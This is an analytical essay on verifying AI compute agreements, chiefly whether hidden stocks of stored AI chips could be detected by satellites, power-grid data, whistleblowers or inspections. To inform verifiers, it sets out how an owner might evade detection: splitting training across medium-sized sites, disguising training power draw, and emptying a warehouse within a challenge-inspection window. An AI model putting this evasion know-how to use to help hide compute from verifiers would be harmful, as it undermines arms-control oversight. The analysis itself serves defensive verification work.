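Even if stored chips emit nothing, their bulk might reveal them. NVIDIA ships each H100 server on its own pallet, in a corrugated box measuring 970 × 711 × 1,178 millimetres. The loaded pallet weighs 191 kilograms. NVIDIA doesn't say which dimension is the height, so the floor areas below assume that the box lies on its largest side, which takes up the most floor space.

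| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pallets | 100,000 chips ÷ 8 | 12,500 |
| Weight | 12,500 × 191 kg | 2,390 tonnes |
| Volume | 12,500 × 0.970 × 0.711 × 1.178 m | 10,200 m³ |
| Floor area in one layer | 12,500 × 0.970 × 1.178 m | 14,300 m² |
| Floor area on four-level shelving, with as much space again for aisles | 14,300 ÷ 4 × 2 | 7,100 m² |
| Truckloads in one layer | 12,500 ÷ 28 | about 450 |
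| Truckloads in two layers | 12,500 ÷ 56 | about 225 |

The truckload figures are based on a standard European trailer, 13.6 metres long and 2.45 metres wide inside, which has room for 14 rows of two boxes. Standing the boxes on their smallest side would reduce the area of a single layer to 8,600 square metres.

The whole stock would take up about a third of a 20,000-square-metre distribution warehouse, which is a common size. A busy warehouse might receive 450 trucks in a week or two. Spread over a year of 250 working days, that would be fewer than two trucks a day. The network equipment would add only a few hundred more pallets. NVIDIA's standard design includes 80 switches for 127 servers, so at the same ratio 12,500 servers would need about 7,900 switches.

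Newer hardware takes up even less room. The same computing power would fit in 617 GB300 racks, at 162 H100-equivalents per rack. The crated racks would weigh about 1,100 tonnes, less than half as much as the H100 servers, and come in about a twentieth as many packages. When switched on, the racks would draw 81 to 86 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling plant.

A running site gets easier to see as it grows, because ten times as many chips need roughly ten times as much power and cooling, but a larger stock of stored chips needs only more space. A million H100s in crates would take up 125,000 pallets on about 71,000 square metres, which is between three and four ordinary warehouses, none of which would need a substation. A larger stock does leave more signs, since more buildings mean more leases, drivers and guards. But a verifier looking at photographs of a large country would still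 have to pick out those few warehouses from a great many others.

### The traces that remain

Stored chips leave almost no evidence outside the building. Someone has to deliver them, protect them, pay for them and keep them dry, and each of these jobs leaves some trace. Owners of other expensive goods have to do the same things, so these traces alone don't show that a building holds chips.

Delivery is the largest visible event in storing chips, but it need not attract attention. NVIDIA ships its servers by common carrier, and the receiving site mainly needs a loading dock or a lift, a secure room and equipment for moving pallets, which any warehouse has. Teague and colleagues make the same point about data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings, where shipments and staff movements are unremarkable. Deliveries are also brief. If the chips arrived before the agreement began, nobody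 may have been watching, and satellite images taken later can't show the delivery.

The traffic after delivery is a little more distinctive. Medicines expire and phones lose value with each new model, so their owners want to ship them out within months. A hidden stock of chips would stay for years, so a well-guarded building with almost no outgoing freight might be worth a visit. But many archives, emergency reserves and stores of spare parts also fit that description, and if the chips share the building with ordinary goods, the traffic will look normal.

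An observer could infer from guards and fences only that the contents are worth stealing. A GB300 rack that costs $5 million and weighs 1.8 tonnes is worth about $2,800 per kilogram, while a $1,000 phone that weighs perhaps 400 grams in its box is worth $2,500 per kilogram. A security firm would have reason to protect both in much the same way, and some medicines are worth far more by weight. Military guards would be more unusual at a civilian warehouse, but they would be normal on a military base.

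Insurance is a better way to tell chips from other goods, because insurers care how much value is in one building. The 617 racks would be worth about $3.1 billion and could be lost in one fire, so an insurer asked to cover them would want to know the address and the contents. Lenders also usually want to know where their collateral is. 龙 reports that Amazon was looking to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a separate, largely debt-funded company and lease them back, which would give outsiders a financial claim on the chips.

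But none of this can be seen from outside the building. A verifier would need a legal right to see the policy or the loan papers, or help from somebody who had seen them. A government can also carry the risk itself and pay out of its own budget, so there may be no policy or loan to find. Published accounts are too coarse to show stored chips separately. According to 龙, Amazon's free cash flow was negative by $7.6 billion in the figures it published in July 2026, but that number combines the racks in warehouses with everything else the company was paying for.

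Humidity control is the weakest of these signs. An owner might well keep the chips dry with a dehumidifier or an air conditioner, but many other buildings have air conditioning too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing packaged units on 43% of US commercial buildings. A warehouse with unusually good climate control is more likely to contain vaccines than accelerators, because medicines often need tighter control than chips do, and many have to stay within a narrow temperature range from factory to pharmacy.

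A verifier could combine these signs. A guarded, dry, quiet building that received a lot of freight shortly before an agreement took effect is more suspicious than one with a single such feature, though no one knows how much more. Combining signs would shorten the list of candidate buildings, but the innocent ones would probably still far outnumber the others, because hidden stocks are much rarer than warehouses. The basic difficulty, as Scher and Thiergart write, is that "AI chips are not particularly physically distinct." They give this as one reason to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret sites later.

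### People who know

Outsiders can learn about stored chips from people who know of them. The clearest public example is Amazon's stock of chips. According to 龙, Business Insider learned of it from internal documents and a recording of a staff meeting, not from satellite images or electricity data. At the September meeting, the finance chief of Amazon's cloud division joked to the executive in charge of AI infrastructure about having turned the company's free cash flow negative. Outsiders thus learned the kind of building, the reason for the delay and the monthly value of the deliveries, which a photograph of a roof would not have shown.

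Amazon's racks are an easy case, though. The company wasn't hiding them from inspectors, many employees had an ordinary reason to know about them, and someone who leaks a company's emails risks losing their job rather than going to prison. A state that kept a forbidden stock would tell fewer people about it and threaten them with harsher punishment for leaking.

Researchers differ somewhat on how far to trust human sources. Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" and point to strong precedent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) agree that such programmes are simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The more cautious judgement seems right for a warehouse, because Scher and Thiergart are considering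 a wide range of claims, including how companies develop their models, which hundreds of researchers may know about.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside the chip, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. All three collect evidence from running chips in known places, so they would record nothing from a hidden stock. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which can still work when every chip is off. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found satellite surveillance in six and whistleblower protections in five. That balance may be reasonable for a running data centre, but whistleblowers matter more than satellites for finding stored chips.

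The number of people who know makes a large difference. Suppose that each of them has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of people

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 people does so is 99% in a single year. With 20 people it is 18% in a year and 63% over five years. The 1% is only an illustration, and people's decisions to talk aren't independent, since one arrest can frighten everybody else into silence. But the calculation shows why secrets that need large staffs tend not to last, and why one that needs only a small staff might.

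A stored stock needs far fewer people than a running one, because large running clusters break constantly. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Many repairs are manual, such as cleaning a fibre connector or plugging it back in, so technicians come and go all the time. Crated chips need a few guards and someone with the keys. Some proposals would also watch where AI researchers work, but stored chips don't need researchers until they are running.

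However, more people knew about the chips at the start, including those who ordered them, paid for them, delivered them and decided to leave them off the declaration. These people will still know about the chips years later, when some of them will have retired, emigrated or fallen out with their employer. Interviews with former buyers, freight managers and accountants may therefore be more useful than interviews with the current guards, who may have seen only sealed boxes. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to work partly through inconsistencies between the answers, which requires at least two people who know enough to contradict each other.

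Protection for witnesses matters as much as opportunity. A witness inside a closed state needs a way to reach the verifier without going through that state's officials, and probably a safe place to live afterwards. National intelligence services can recruit sources without the other side's consent, but their findings are harder to use in public, because showing the evidence may expose the person who supplied it and third countries can't easily check it. A tip may also be mistaken, or invented for money or revenge. But even an imperfect tip can supply an address, which is what a verifier most lacks when there are thousands of similar warehouses to choose from.

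## Would switching on a hidden stock give it away?

Outsiders would probably notice a hidden stock if its owner ran it for months as one large cluster. They could easily miss the same chips spread over a dozen medium-sized sites, and they might notice even a large cluster too late to stop it.

The argument for worrying less about storage is roughly that chips in crates compute nothing, so they do no harm until someone installs them. Installing enough of them to matter takes a building, tens of megawatts and a cooling plant, and training then takes months. On this view, inspectors can leave the warehouses alone, watch for new running sites and step in before the forbidden model is finished. The crated chips also fall further behind newer ones every year.

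Much of this argument is correct, since nobody can train a model on chips that have no power. But outsiders might not spot the running site soon enough, and waiting might do the owner little harm. The argument also assumes that the owner still wants to hide the chips, but hiding them is unnecessary once an agreement has collapsed.

### What satellites find

People who discuss hidden data centres often treat 10 megawatts as the smallest size that a satellite search can find. The figure comes largely from a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

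Four misses are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one open study can't establish the smallest site a better-funded search would find. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a perfect score on large data centres doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 59,000 false leads.

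Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks. They give no detection probabilities.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large cooling plant | Good; hiding the site is difficult but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly good, unless the owner hides the site |
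| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hotels and hospitals | Much worse |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive outward sign |

Smaller sites also have less conspicuous power supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check. Anyone looking for a hidden site of that size would still have to distinguish it from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

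An owner who tries to hide the site can make it harder to detect than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out a hidden facility even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The owner might generate power on site, so that no utility sees the load. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough for 100,000 H100s. An existing industrial plant could mask the chips' heat because it already gives off plenty of its own. Teague and colleagues consider an undersea site less likely than an underground one or a disguised factory, mainly because technicians couldn't reach the cables and switches to repair them.

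The best public search so far, by Epoch AI, has identified sites housing about 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that it counts, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then check them against permits and company disclosures. A secret site would produce little news and perhaps no honest permit. In 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

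### What the electricity grid shows

A search of electricity data can find far smaller sites than a satellite can. Parshall tested how well such a search would find clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s in servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds around 60%, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so a cluster in a house would use as much electricity as 20 homes and would need a second air conditioner running all year.

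Parshall's simplest test is to look for customers whose load never drops. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half their peak. Training runs around the clock, which keeps the average close to the peak. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of the peak in a typical month. An inspector could visit the few customers with such a profile. The owner could avoid this profile by running the chips only in business hours, but would then need twice as many to do the same work.

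The same load can also be seen further upstream, on the feeder that carries power from a local substation to its customers. A feeder usually carries about 6 megawatts split over three wires, and a 16-chip cluster takes about 2% of the average load on one wire. During the day, ordinary equipment switching on and off can hide a change that small. At night, the jump when the cluster starts is seven or eight times the typical background variation, at least on the roughly one-megawatt substation meter that Parshall examined.

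Meters at several levels of the grid make the search more sensitive, because the power entering a branch has to match the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If a substation sends out 26 kilowatts more than the customers' meters record, someone is using the difference. In data from the Caltech campus, subtracting one reading from the other made a 26-kilowatt jump stand out at five to seven times the background, even during the day.

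Utilities have already found thousands of hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. That averages about 24 kilowatts per site, almost the same as 16 H100s draw. The utility, BC Hydro, compared feeder readings with meter readings, used around 9,000 devices to narrow down the locations, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

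A cluster behind a larger customer's meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes that an owner would choose a host using at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could host 16 chips. Far fewer could hide a large cluster. The 20,000 H100s needed for a two-year run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories, use enough power to hide that load. Grid data can't show which site is hiding the chips, but it can give inspectors a list of sites to check.

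These results all assume, as Parshall states, that the verifier can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a rule-breaking private company. It is much less reasonable when the government owns the chips, because it may also control the utility and can alter the readings before any foreigner sees them. Parshall also leaves off-grid power for later work. To find a stock hidden by a state, the method would need foreign-owned or tamper-proof meters at thousands of points on that state's grid, and accepting them would be a much larger concession than letting satellites pass overhead.

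An owner could also move the chips into a declared data centre and pass off their work as a permitted service to customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect this with a power meter outside the operator's control. The method detects the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training produces. In simulations using power data from a mathematical model, it caught at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small training tests, that disguise also raised the computing power needed by 93% to 267%. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm, and detecting training is not evidence of a violation at a site where training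 is allowed.

### Splitting the chips among smaller sites

An owner can keep each site below the 10-megawatt threshold by dividing the chips among several sites. This is impractical with ordinary training, because the chips exchange results after every step and need very fast connections. DiLoCo, a newer family of methods, reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then all the sites average their changes and continue.

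Splitting wastes computing power in two main ways. Copies that train apart drift apart, so averaging them loses some of the progress. Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the model, and pouring more and more training into a model that is too small gives diminishing returns. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, multiplies the two losses together. For a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run over 34 small sites, only 37% of the calculation remains after the losses from splitting, and the model's poor size reduces this to 62.5% of that:

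0.37 × 0.625 = 0.23

The run therefore produces a model about as good as one data centre could produce with 23% of the calculations. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that also produced the draft treaty, estimates the cheapest way to reach several sizes with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and no more than 16 H100-equivalents per site:

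| Size of run, after losses from splitting | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

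At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, splitting costs about three times as much as using one site, and at 10<sup>26</sup> it is extremely wasteful. However, this depends heavily on the connection speed. Parshall adjusted Rahman's simulator, assumed one gigabit per second instead of 100 megabits, and found that 298 small sites would be enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Both results also extrapolate a long way, since Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

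MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an illicit training network would need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, so someone would almost certainly report it. This is convincing if each site has 16 chips, but the only reason to keep sites that small is to stay below the registration limit. A developer with a hidden stock is already breaking the agreement, so it has little reason to stay below that limit.

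Medium-sized sites suit that owner much better. By Parshall's estimate, 12 sites of 2,048 H100s each could finish a 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run in two years, using 24,576 chips in total, only about a quarter more than a single site would need. Each site would draw 3.3 megawatts, almost the same as the largest data centre that Clymer's program missed. Satellites alone might not find any of the 12. Trusted grid data would still narrow the search considerably, because fewer than a thousand American sites could hide a load that size behind their own.

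Some uses of a stock lose little when the chips are split among several sites. Rahman studied the first, longest phase of training because it needs the most communication, and notes that later fine-tuning is easier to distribute. Running a finished model for many users or tasks is easier still, since each site can work on its own. An owner who already had a strong model could run it on hidden chips at scattered sites from the first day.

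*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. That may be too pessimistic for the largest runs, but medium-sized sites are already hard to detect.

### How much warning there would be

Before a run can start, the owner has to prepare a site, supply power and cooling, and install, connect and test the racks. The times below are rough engineering estimates for a cluster of tens of megawatts.

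| Stage | Usual time | Possible while the chips are still in crates? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One to three years for a new building, months for a conversion | Yes |
| Power | One to five years for a large grid connection, months for generators | Yes |
| Cooling | Three to twelve months, alongside the power work | Yes |
| Racks | One to four weeks | No |
| Network | One to four weeks, alongside the racks | Mostly, since workers can lay cables early |
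| Testing | Days to a few weeks | Only on a sample |

Real projects vary widely in how long they take. 龙 reports that Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so that builders can live near a site for the two or three years before it is finished. The operator of a part-submerged data centre off Shanghai completed the first phase of construction in October 2025 and began operating seven months later, in May 2026, at just 2.3 megawatts. Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in a disused factory in Memphis in 2024, is at the fast end. According to Nvidia's announcement that year, the site and its 100,000-chip cluster were built in 122 days, and training started only 19 days after the first rack arrived.

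An owner can complete the slow stages before moving any chips. Starting from a bare field would take years, but an owner with an empty, powered hall could plausibly start training within three weeks to two months of opening the crates. The best chance of an early warning is therefore to spot the prepared site by its substation and cooling plant while the hall is still empty. But if an agreement forced companies to shut down clusters, there might be many finished data centres with spare halls, and the owner could use one of those.

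The warning time also depends on the length of the run. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, which is Parshall's assumption, chips finish a run in:

seconds = operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4)

| Stock | Power when running | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 32 MW | 18 hours | 73 days | 2 years |
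| 100,000 H100s | about 150 MW | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 146 days |
| 1,000 GB300 racks | 132 to 140 MW, plus cooling | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 90 days |

These figures ignore breakdowns and assume that a huge cluster is as efficient as a small one, so the real times would be longer. For comparison, Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The last row represents about as much hardware as Amazon expected in August 2026. An owner with that much hardware in crates and a prepared hall might finish a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 28 days (19 + 9) and a 10<sup>27</sup> run in 109 days (19 + 90). The larger run would take about seven months if the owner started with a disused factory and matched xAI's speed, and more than two years with an ordinary construction project.

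A larger stock is easier to spot but leaves less time to respond. The owner of 20,000 H100s needs to stay hidden for two years, so satellites, defectors and inspectors have many chances to expose the operation. A breakout with 1,000 GB300 racks would be easy to see from the air but could be over within four months. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a thermal satellite company's sales page, claims that customers can detect the date a data centre goes live. Even if that works on a site nobody was expecting, governments still have to confirm what the heat is, demand an inspection and agree on a response. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, detection after switch-on comes too late in every row, because the owner crosses the limit within a day.

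An agreement would change how long an owner is willing to train. In an open market, long runs lose out, because a competitor who starts later has better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware value for money, software efficiency and spending. These currently grow by factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, so the terms sum to 2.67 and T is about four and a half months. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which makes T 740 days. An effective agreement would therefore make slow, small-scale runs worthwhile, which are the hardest to see but give observers the most time to find them.

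Detection doesn't have to be certain to put an owner off. Parshall gives the usual condition, which is that a rational owner cheats only if the chance of being caught is below:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the owner's gain from success would equal its loss from the penalty, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the gain would be nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. A government that expects a decisive advantage from a forbidden model would be in the second position, and it would have to be caught while others can still do something about it.

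### What waiting costs the owner

Hidden stocks are supposed to lose value over time because newer chips do more for the same money. Rahman uses an Epoch AI estimate that chips improve by this measure 1.37 times a year. If a chip's value falls exactly as fast as its replacements improve, the fraction of its value left after t years is 1 ÷ 1.37<sup>t</sup>. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes a rate of 1.06 instead, which makes the decline much slower.

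| Years in storage | Value left at today's rate | Value left at 6% a year | Value left with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 75% | 100% |

At today's rate, someone who hides $1 billion of chips for five years ends up with computing power that would cost about $210 million to buy new. That heavy loss gives a company a good reason not to hoard. But apart from the few that fail in storage, the chips still do as many calculations per second as before. If a limit prevents the owner from buying replacements, this capacity matters more than the price of new chips. Software also improves, and at 50% a year, three years of progress would let the same chips train a model that once needed 1.5<sup>3</sup> = 3.4 times as much computing power, provided the owner had access to the new methods.

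The rental market in October 2026 didn't show the expected decline either. The B200 rented for $6.01 an hour on the index that 龙 cites, about 40% above its January low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A B200 counts as 2.25 H100-equivalents, so it rented for $6.01 ÷ 2.25 = $2.67 per H100-equivalent. Four years after it first shipped, the H100 rented for about as much as the B200 for the same amount of computing, though the comparison is approximate because the prices come from different indices.

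The market may have softened since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply "in recent weeks". But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rental prices for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the week to 28 November, while the price for the newer B300 fell. One week of mixed prices isn't enough to show whether old chips will soon lose their value. High rents are also an imperfect guide to the value of a hidden stock, because customers are paying for chips that already have power, and power has been scarce.

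A halt on new chips would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting to use a hidden stock. The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop hardware progress altogether, and the more it succeeded, the closer chips hidden on the first day would stay to the best available. Their owner could then wait years for the other side to become less watchful or for the agreement to break down, limited mainly by the chips' slow physical ageing.

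## What could inspectors establish inside a warehouse?

Inspectors could check a declared store of chips within days. Opening a small random sample of crates would expose any large fraud, as long as the inspectors can tell a real server from a good copy. An undeclared store is much harder to find because it may be a single building, which a random sample of warehouses would probably miss. Without a tip, inspectors might have to search nearly every warehouse in the country.

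### Searching for one building

Suppose an owner hides chips at k sites among N buildings that could hold them. Inspectors visit buildings at random, never the same one twice, and always recognise the chips when they reach the right place. Once they have visited a share s of the buildings, each hidden site has escaped with probability 1 − s, and all k have escaped with probability of about (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site:

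visits ≈ N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>)

Parshall applies this formula to running chips. A 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run on clusters of 16 H100s would need about 131 sites, hidden among the roughly 235,000 American sites that could conceal one. Finding at least one cluster would take about 5,300 visits over two years, which is manageable given that the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

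The owner of those clusters has to spread them out because a large load behind one meter would attract attention, but chips stored without power can be kept together. The same 131 × 16 = 2,096 H100s would fill 262 server crates, about ten truckloads, and fit in a corner of one warehouse. With k = 1, the formula gives 0.95 × N, or about 223,000 visits for the same N buildings, 42 times as many as the scattered clusters require.

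The number of warehouses in a large country depends on what counts as one. *Warehouses were the most common U.S. commercial building type as of 2018* (Marohl, 2021) counts just over a million American warehouse and storage buildings, including rental storage units. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* lists only 23,904 private establishments in the second quarter of 2026, because it covers businesses that mainly store goods for others. It leaves out most factories, shops and military bases that store their own goods, and a state hiding accelerators would probably prefer to use one of those sites.

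| Where inspectors search | Buildings (N) | Visits to find a single store | Visits to find one of ten stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US warehouse and storage buildings | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 259,000 |
| Businesses that store goods for others | 24,000 | 22,800 | 6,200 |
| Warehouses around one port (invented example) | 200 | 190 | about 50 |

Limiting the list to warehouses large enough to hold the whole stock would shorten it, but not by enough. A stock of 100,000 crated H100s takes up about 7,100 square metres, or 76,000 square feet. Marohl puts the total floor space of American warehouses at 17.4 billion square feet, so at most 228,000 of them can be that large. Finding one store among them would still take up to 217,000 visits. The owner could also split the stock among ten average-sized buildings, which would put the full million warehouses back on the list and raise the visits needed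 to 259,000.

These figures are optimistic because an inspector may walk past the right crates. If inspectors find the crates on only half of their visits to the right building, Parshall calculates that finding a single site takes 4.4 passes through the list. For 24,000 buildings, that is about 106,000 visits instead of 22,800. The real number could be higher, since crates that one inspector misses will probably be missed by the next.

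The owner might also move the chips into a building that inspectors have already cleared. If the owner moved them at random among N buildings between visits, earlier visits would not narrow the search, and each new visit would have a 1 in N chance of finding them. Inspectors would then need about 3N visits for a 95% chance of success, or 72,000 visits for 24,000 buildings. Few owners would move the chips that often, because it would be a lot of work and involve more people, but a single move at the right moment might be enough to avoid detection.

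### How a tip or a delivery record helps

A good tip can reduce N to one. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a US Commerce Department agent's affidavit in a smuggling case, describes an example. On 10 May 2025, a representative of a logistics company told agents about 14 pallets in a leased New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched two men covering Nvidia labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand, "Sandkyan". The agents seized about $30 million worth of hardware.

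The agents would have learned much less from the paperwork alone, because the orders normally gave only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. The representative knew more because they had watched at least one earlier shipment being unpacked and taken photographs. The representative also knew that every shipment for this client went on to the same warehouse in New York, which gave the agents a second address.

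Records become more useful once agents know what to look for. Fox's colleagues searched the New York shipping company's export filings and found goods described as "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" from March 2025 onwards. Those names would have meant little to anyone before the raid. A verifier could likewise use a false description found in one warehouse to trace other deliveries.

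Trade records can also raise the first suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, American officials noticed such a gap at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion worth of* reports that US inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that officials found export-controlled chips there still in their boxes.

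Boxed chips at a data centre prove little, since they may only be waiting for installation. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Still, a gap between imports and declared capacity narrows the search to a particular company and its buildings, which random visits can't do. Import records don't help find chips made inside the country, as Wasil and colleagues point out.

### The right to enter an undeclared building

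Knowing a warehouse's address helps inspectors only if they are allowed to go there. Wasil and colleagues class inspections among the methods that need the suspected country's approval. If an agreement covered only declared sites, inspectors could not visit an undeclared warehouse to check a tip. They would need the right to carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites the host has not declared.

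Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member that accuses another of a violation can name a site for a "challenge inspection", and inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after giving notice. The host then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, and it may cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years in force, so nobody knows how well one would work against a determined host.

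In 120 hours, the owner could empty the warehouse of chips without hurrying. The 617 GB300 racks that match 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,100 tonnes with their crates. At 24 tonnes per truck, that is 46 truckloads, or one every two and a half hours. The chemical convention partly addresses this by requiring the host to record every vehicle that leaves the site, starting no later than 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country.

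A verifier could improve on that by watching the gate with satellites or local observers before announcing the visit. If dozens of heavy trucks then left a normally quiet warehouse, the verifier would have new evidence and perhaps another site to inspect. A much shorter deadline would also help, and it would be reasonable because a warehouse has few of the dangerous processes that can justify delay at a chemical plant. The host would probably still object if the warehouse was on a military base.

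Challenge inspections will always be few, because each one is an accusation and the accused may make one in return. A limit of 20 a year, for instance, would be useless for searching 24,000 buildings at random but might be plenty for following up good tips.

### Checking a declared store

Checking a declared store is easier because inspectors know where it is and what should be there. Suppose an owner declares 12,500 crates, each holding one H100 server with eight chips. Inspectors would begin by counting the crates, which would show whether any were missing, but not what the others contained. They could also weigh each crate on a pallet scale. NVIDIA's loaded pallet weighs 191 kilograms, so an empty crate would be noticeably light, though the owner could make up the weight with a few steel plates.

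The inspectors next open a sample of crates. They have to draw the sample themselves, at random from a numbered list of the whole store, because a host who picks the crates will pick genuine ones. If 5% of the crates contain dummies, the chance that a random sample of n crates misses them all is about 0.95<sup>n</sup>. Opening 59 crates reduces this to 4.8%, which gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

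| Crates with dummies | Chips missing | Crates to open for a 95% chance of finding a dummy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (20%) | 20,000 | 14 |
| 625 (5%) | 5,000 | 59 |
| 125 (1%) | 1,000 | 295 |
| 13 (0.1%) | 104 | about 2,570 |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 |

The frauds that matter most are therefore the easiest to catch. The 20,000 H100s that could train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years are a fifth of this store, so checking 14 crates would probably reveal that they were missing. A theft of eight chips is nearly impossible to find by sampling, but a verifier could accept that unless many stores each lost a few chips.

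Opening crates is reasonably quick. The best public example comes from the smugglers in Fox's case, who believed that the undercover agent had stolen their goods. Before paying $1 million to get them back, they sent six people to check them. In one day, the six opened every box and compared the contents with a list of 179 items, including 91 H200 baseboards (boards that each carry eight accelerators). At that rate, a team of six could check 59 crates in about a third of a day, 295 in under two days, and all 12,500 in 70 days. Whole servers are heavier than most of the items on that list, so checking crates of them would take longer.

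The sample sizes assume that inspectors will recognise any dummy in a crate they open. If dummies pass inspection half the time, the sample needed to detect a 5% fraud rises from 59 crates to 119. If they always pass, opening more crates won't help, and the inspectors need a better test.

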